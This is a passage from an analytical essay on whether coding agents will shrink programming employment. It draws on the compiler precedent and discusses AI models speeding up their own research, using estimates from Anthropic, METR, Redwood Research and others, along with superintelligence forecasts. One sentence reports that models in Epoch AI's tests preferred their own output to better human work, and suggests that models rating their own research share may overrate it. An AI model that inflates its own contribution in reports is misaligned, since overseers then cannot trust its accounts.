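In the last row, employers could make the whole reduction without dismissing anybody, by not replacing the 4.5 per cent of developers who leave each year. They would then hire no beginners. But a jump in productivity would make software cheaper, and output might grow much faster than 9.3 per cent, though the two sides disagree about how much faster.

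Narayanan and Kapoor think there is plenty of unmet demand for software, since people already use agents to make small one-off tools that nobody would have paid a programmer to write. They also expect agents to leave a lot of work for people. They divide software development into deciding what to build, building it, and answering for the result, and say agents have mainly sped up the building. As agents learn to make more of the decisions, every competitor can make those decisions equally well, so companies will compete on harder ones that still need people.

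Sceptics doubt that there is enough unmet demand for software. Bessen himself describes how cheaper cloth created textile jobs for over a century, until people had as much cloth as they wanted and further automation only cut employment. Fortune (2026) points to bookkeepers, who lost jobs to accounting software even as the wider accounting industry grew. Schmidt (2026) argues that companies are short of good ideas for software, not of developers to carry them out.

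Another objection is that agents can also do the new work. *Jevons Inversion* takes its title from the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal, and it objects that the usual version of this argument assumes the same people will do the additional work. Compilers also did part of the work on every new program, so the difference is how much of it agents do. If compilers cut the labour in a program to a third, customers had to buy three times as many programs to keep programmers' total hours the same. If agents leave people a tenth of the work, customers have to buy ten times as many, and the number keeps rising as agents improve.

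Customers may also write the new software themselves. Schmidt expects most of it to come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who have never hired a developer and never will. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that FORTRAN and COBOL also raised hopes that everyone would program, and that this never happened. Their claim is too strong, because engineers at General Motors did write much of their own FORTRAN. But professional programming grew at the same time, so amateurs do not necessarily replace professionals.

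The two sides should expect to see different things over the next few years.

| | If demand outruns the saving | If it does not | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' jobs | Growth continues as agents do more | Growth stops, then reverses | Up 1.4% in 2025 |
| Vacancies | The recovery spreads to junior roles | It stays with senior roles or fades | Mostly senior, possibly stalled |
| Pay | Rises faster than pay elsewhere | Falls behind, eventually for senior staff too | Median about level with prices |
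| New software | Professionals direct most of it | Agents and customers produce it without them | No good count |

So far the evidence fits a middle course, in which demand grows fast enough to keep experienced developers employed but too slowly to create jobs for many new ones. Most of the official counts describe 2025, before the strongest current agents existed, so they would not yet show a sharper rise or fall.

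### How beginners learn

Compilers made it easier to become a programmer, since newcomers no longer had to learn to allocate registers. They also left beginners useful work. In the 1960s, junior programmers wrote code to their seniors' designs and learned to design by seeing which programs worked.

Coding agents now do that kind of junior work. Suppose a firm pays a beginner $80,000 a year for routine programming that is worth $70,000 to it. Training that person costs the firm $10,000 a year, which it can recover if the beginner stays and becomes a good developer. If an agent can do the same work for $5,000, hiring the beginner saves the firm only that $5,000, so the training costs $75,000 a year. Few firms will pay that when a trained developer can leave for a competitor. The System Development Corporation lost many of its trainees this way, but the Air Force was paying for their training.

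The payroll study offers some support for this account. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and formal courses. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations where people learn mainly by practice, as developers do when they discover which shortcuts cause trouble two years later. The researchers call these results only suggestive, and the result for young workers mostly disappears when they control for education.

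Agents could also speed up learning. They can explain unfamiliar code at any hour, and a beginner can now attempt a complete application in the first month. But beginners who complete more tasks with help, as in the company experiments with GitHub Copilot, have not necessarily learned more.

Students are already reacting. Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) describes a difficult market for new graduates, and *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* reports that its author, a teacher, sees fewer students each year who want to learn to program. The 1987 *Maariv* article that predicted programming had no future also cited a fall in the number of American students choosing computer science, which it attributed to shrinking demand. Demand then grew for decades. If that happens again, employers will be short of experienced developers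 in the 2030s because they hired so few beginners in the 2020s. Employers who expect agents to do the senior work by then have little reason to train beginners now.

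## Does the precedent hold when the tool helps build its successor?

Whether employers today should train beginners depends on how good coding agents will be in the 2030s. A forecaster who relied on the history of compilers would expect slow improvement, with plenty of work left for people. But compilers are only one case, and language models already do part of the research that produces better language models.

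### Choosing a reference class

To use a reference class, a forecaster collects similar past cases, counts how they turned out, and adjusts for known differences. This is hard with very few cases. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for small samples is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Programmers' jobs grew after compilers arrived, so from that single case the rule gives a 2 in 3 chance that they will grow after the next tool. If jobs grew after each of ten programming tools, the chance rises to 11 in 12.

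Ten tools, from assemblers to spreadsheets, do not count as ten separate experiments, because they had too much in common. The fourth-generation languages of the 1970s and 1980s, which produced reports and database queries from short descriptions, also worked by fixed rules, and companies bought them while hardware prices were still falling. If cheap hardware caused most of the growth in jobs, the growth that followed each later tool had the same cause, and the sample size is still close to one.

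The choice of class matters even more than the number of cases.

| Reference class | Examples | Jobs in the occupation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tools | Assemblers, compilers, fourth-generation languages | Grew |
| Machines that came to do the whole task | Automatic telephone exchanges, push-button lifts, electronic calculation | Fell, often to almost nothing |
| All occupations in the 1950 US census | About 270 occupations | Automation eliminated one, lift operator, by Bessen's count |

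The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American cities that switched to automatic telephone exchanges between 1920 and 1940. The number of young women working as operators fell by more than half. Later generations of young women found other jobs, but existing operators were less likely to be working ten years later.

Forecasters who class language models with programming tools will therefore expect more jobs, and those who class them with telephone exchanges will expect very few, though neither group has looked at evidence about language models. A machine also belongs in the second class only once it does the whole task, so forecasters can use that class to consider what might happen to programmers if agents did the whole task, but not to predict whether agents will.

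A technology can also move from one class to the other. In Bessen's textile example, machines had taken over 98 per cent of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth before the number of weavers began to fall.

Suppose the number of programming jobs would fall by 80 per cent if agents took over all of the work within ten years, and grow by 20 per cent if they did not. The expected change is then a 10 per cent rise if the chance of full automation is 10 per cent, and a 10 per cent fall if the chance is 30 per cent. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how fast agents will improve, which depends partly on how much they contribute to their own improvement.

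### Compilers that compiled themselves

Compilers helped build their successors almost from the start. Around 1959 the US Navy Electronics Laboratory had a compiler for its language NELIAC that was written in NELIAC. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a LISP compiler in LISP and had it compile itself by running it in an existing interpreter. IBM wrote most of its optimising compiler FORTRAN H in FORTRAN, so the compiler could optimise itself.

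The benefit of compiling a compiler with itself runs out quickly. Suppose a new version of a compiler produces programs that run 20 per cent faster. Its makers first compile its source with the old version, which gives them a new compiler that runs at the old speed. Compiling the same source with this new compiler produces one that runs 20 per cent faster. A third round changes nothing, because both copies of the new compiler produce the same output from the same source. GCC's developers use this as a test, building the compiler three times and checking that the second and third results are identical. Any further gain requires somebody to think of another optimisation and add it to the source.

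In 1958 Backus argued that automatic programming and research on mechanising thought would help each other. Writing an efficient program for a complex task could itself count as thinking, he said, so progress in mechanising thought would lead to better automatic programming. He also said that work on translators would add to the general understanding of complex information processing, and that automatic programming would let researchers write long experimental programs they could not otherwise write.

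This last prediction soon came true. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program at IBM, which used an extended version of FORTRAN, was proving theorems by 1959. But artificial intelligence contributed little to ordinary compilers for the next half-century, so for most of that time Backus's loop worked in only one direction.

### Proebsting's estimate

In 1998 Todd Proebsting of Microsoft Research proposed, half in jest, that advances in compilers doubled the speed of programs every 18 years. Hardware was then doubling in speed about every 18 months. Turning on the optimisations in a good compiler made typical programs about four times as fast. If that gain took 36 years of research, compilers had improved by about 4 per cent a year, compared with about 60 per cent for hardware. Proebsting suggested that language researchers might achieve more by working on programmers' productivity.

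The calculation assumes that compilers optimised nothing 36 years earlier. FORTRAN I was already optimising loops in 1957, so the estimate may be too high. The estimate also depends on the type of program. In 2001 Kevin Scott of the University of Virginia repeated the calculation with a standard set of benchmarks. Optimisation made programs that worked mainly with integers about three times as fast, and numerical programs about eight times as fast. Over 36 years, those gains come to roughly 3 and 6 per cent a year.

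A more direct test is to compare an old compiler with a new one. In 2022 the programmer Arseny Kapoulkine compared versions of LLVM released about ten years apart. The newer one took twice as long to compile with optimisation, and most of the programs it produced ran 10 to 20 per cent faster. At that rate, compiler improvements would double program speed every 38 to 73 years.

These figures measure only the speed of object programs. Other tools did make the next compiler easier to build. For example, Yacc, which Stephen Johnson wrote at Bell Labs in the 1970s, took a description of a language's grammar and generated the part of the compiler that analyses the source program's structure.

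### Why the loop did not accelerate

Suppose that doubling a tool's quality makes research on the tool *f* times as fast, and that the next doubling needs *d* times as much research as the last. Then:

```
time for next doubling  =  time for last doubling x d / f
```

Progress accelerates only if *f* is greater than *d*. If compiler researchers spend a tenth of their week waiting for programs to run, doubling the programs' speed saves them 5 per cent of the week, so *f* is about 1.05. If the easy optimisations are already in use and the next doubling takes twice as much research, *d* is 2, and a doubling that took 18 years will be followed by one that takes 34.

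These inputs are invented, but *f* could not have been much above 1 for a compiler, because people still had to think of every optimisation. *d* was probably high too, since a program can only become as fast as the machine allows. Language models could have a much higher *f*, because they can do some of the research themselves, but nobody knows what their *d* is.

### How much AI research does AI do?

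Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic's scale comes from a proposal by Ho in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. O\*NET is the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation.

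Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, which is a serious weakness. In Epoch AI's tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people, so Anthropic's models may also overrate their own part in research. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these measurements.

Even an accurate share would not show how much human work Claude had replaced. If people did 100 units of research before and still do 100, and Claude leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have done, its share is 35 out of 135, or 26 per cent. The extra units might also be the least valuable.

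Figures from two dates are a poor basis for extrapolation. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 51 per cent in February 2027. If it follows the S-shaped curve common when a new technology replaces an old one, it will be over 90 per cent by then. The remaining work may also be harder to hand over than the first quarter of the work was.

Other measurements suggest that models are improving at research itself. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing a published paper's results from its code and data, and had nearly solved it fifteen months later. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and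 64 per cent by April 2026. Choosing a good next step is closer to having ideas than anything a compiler did, but it is easier than deciding which project is worth starting.

### Is AI progress speeding up?

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion.

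Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data give from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. That lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

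METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The data-visualisation group Globaia summarises another finding, that the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI working alone cannot yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training.

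Progress can also accelerate without such a loop. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when models could do very little research. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI research needs people to design experiments and computing power to run them, and computing power is scarce, as machine time was for programmers in 1954. If agents let a team design three times as many experiments but the team has no more chips, it can run only the best third, so it learns more than before but not three times as much.

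Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, modelled the first part of this chain. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that code and other work contribute equally to output. If a researcher then produces eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or 2.83. This multiplier barely changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mainly speeds up less important code, and to about 2 if the new code is also 1.83 times as wordy. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

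Kwa then used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. Making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes progress only 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require making them 3.5 times as productive.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts that factor higher, guessing 5, and reads a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about 8. It disputes Anthropic's claim that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain the company had observed, or a factor of about 40.

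METR's assessment allows a rough check. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied it by about 1.67. The last column of the table shows how much more productive researchers would have to be to speed up progress by that factor, assuming the same type of formula throughout.

| Estimate | Labour factor needed to double progress | Labour factor implied by METR's assessment |
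|---|---|---|
| Formula used by Kwa | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Redwood Research's guess | 5 | 3.3 |
| AI Futures model, as Redwood reads it | 8 | 4.6 |
| Anthropic's claim | About 40 | About 15 |

Anthropic's staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI. This is roughly consistent with the first three rows but far below 15, so Anthropic probably underestimated how much its researchers' productivity affects progress. This check is no more reliable than METR's guess about AI's share, and METR's range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3.

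METR took a similar view of Anthropic's caution in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Forecasts in November 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reasons are METR's assessment and the speed of progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics.

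The strength of the comparison with mathematics depends on how easily researchers can check AI research. A computer can verify a formal proof with little computing power, and a valid proof is conclusive. A training experiment produces a score, but it may take days and a lot of computing power, and the score may not measure what the researchers care about. AI research is still easier to check than most office work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees with sceptics that current models cannot automate all white-collar work, partly because they lack basic abilities to learn.

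Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. They gave different odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. Erdil said about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo said more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, he and Matthew Barnett argued that research depends heavily on experiments and data, so automating only the researchers would speed it up less than many people expect.

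Kokotajlo's group builds the feedback loop into its forecasts. In *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025, AI surpasses the best human coders by March 2027 and makes research on better algorithms about five times as fast. More capable researchers follow within months. A revised model in December 2025 moved full automation of coding back by several years, but by November 2026 Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

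Like the ten programming tools, these forecasts are not independent. The forecasters debate one another and draw on much of the same evidence. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

The outcome in 2029 will not settle who reasoned better, but it can be used to score the forecasts. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If there is no intelligence explosion, Erdil's forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.04 and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. If there is one, Erdil's forecast scores 0.64 and the other still scores 0.25. Erdil also made predictions that can be checked sooner. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human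 speed.

### Forecasts already due

Some forecasts made since the start of 2025 have already reached their deadlines.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Economists and AI experts, 2025: AI would cut task times by 38 to 39% in METR's first trial | Mid-2025 | False: tasks took 19% longer |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software | Mid-2025 | Late: about 75% that summer, over 85% in 2026 |
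| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI would write 90% of code | June to September 2025 | False for the industry, about a year late at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI might write essentially all code | March 2026 | Did not happen, though he had said only "may" |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025: an automated research intern | September 2026 | True by OpenAI's own measurements |

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. In April 2025 Google's chief executive put AI's share of the company's new code at well over 30 per cent, so 90 per cent across the industry was far off. Anthropic reported passing 90 per cent for its own code contributions in September 2026, 18 months after the forecast. Amodei had forecast three to six months. The six-month forecast for FORTRAN was wrong by a similar factor.

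If throwaway scripts are included, Amodei may have been nearly right about Anthropic, but the share of code a tool writes is a weak measure of automation, however it is counted. By late 1958, compilers were producing more than half of the 704's new machine instructions, and programmers still had plenty to do. Amodei had also said that programmers would still need to specify what a program should do and settle its overall design.

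OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines its research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is modest, and people still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028. Outsiders will be able to judge whether it met that target only if OpenAI says beforehand which of those decisions the system has to make.
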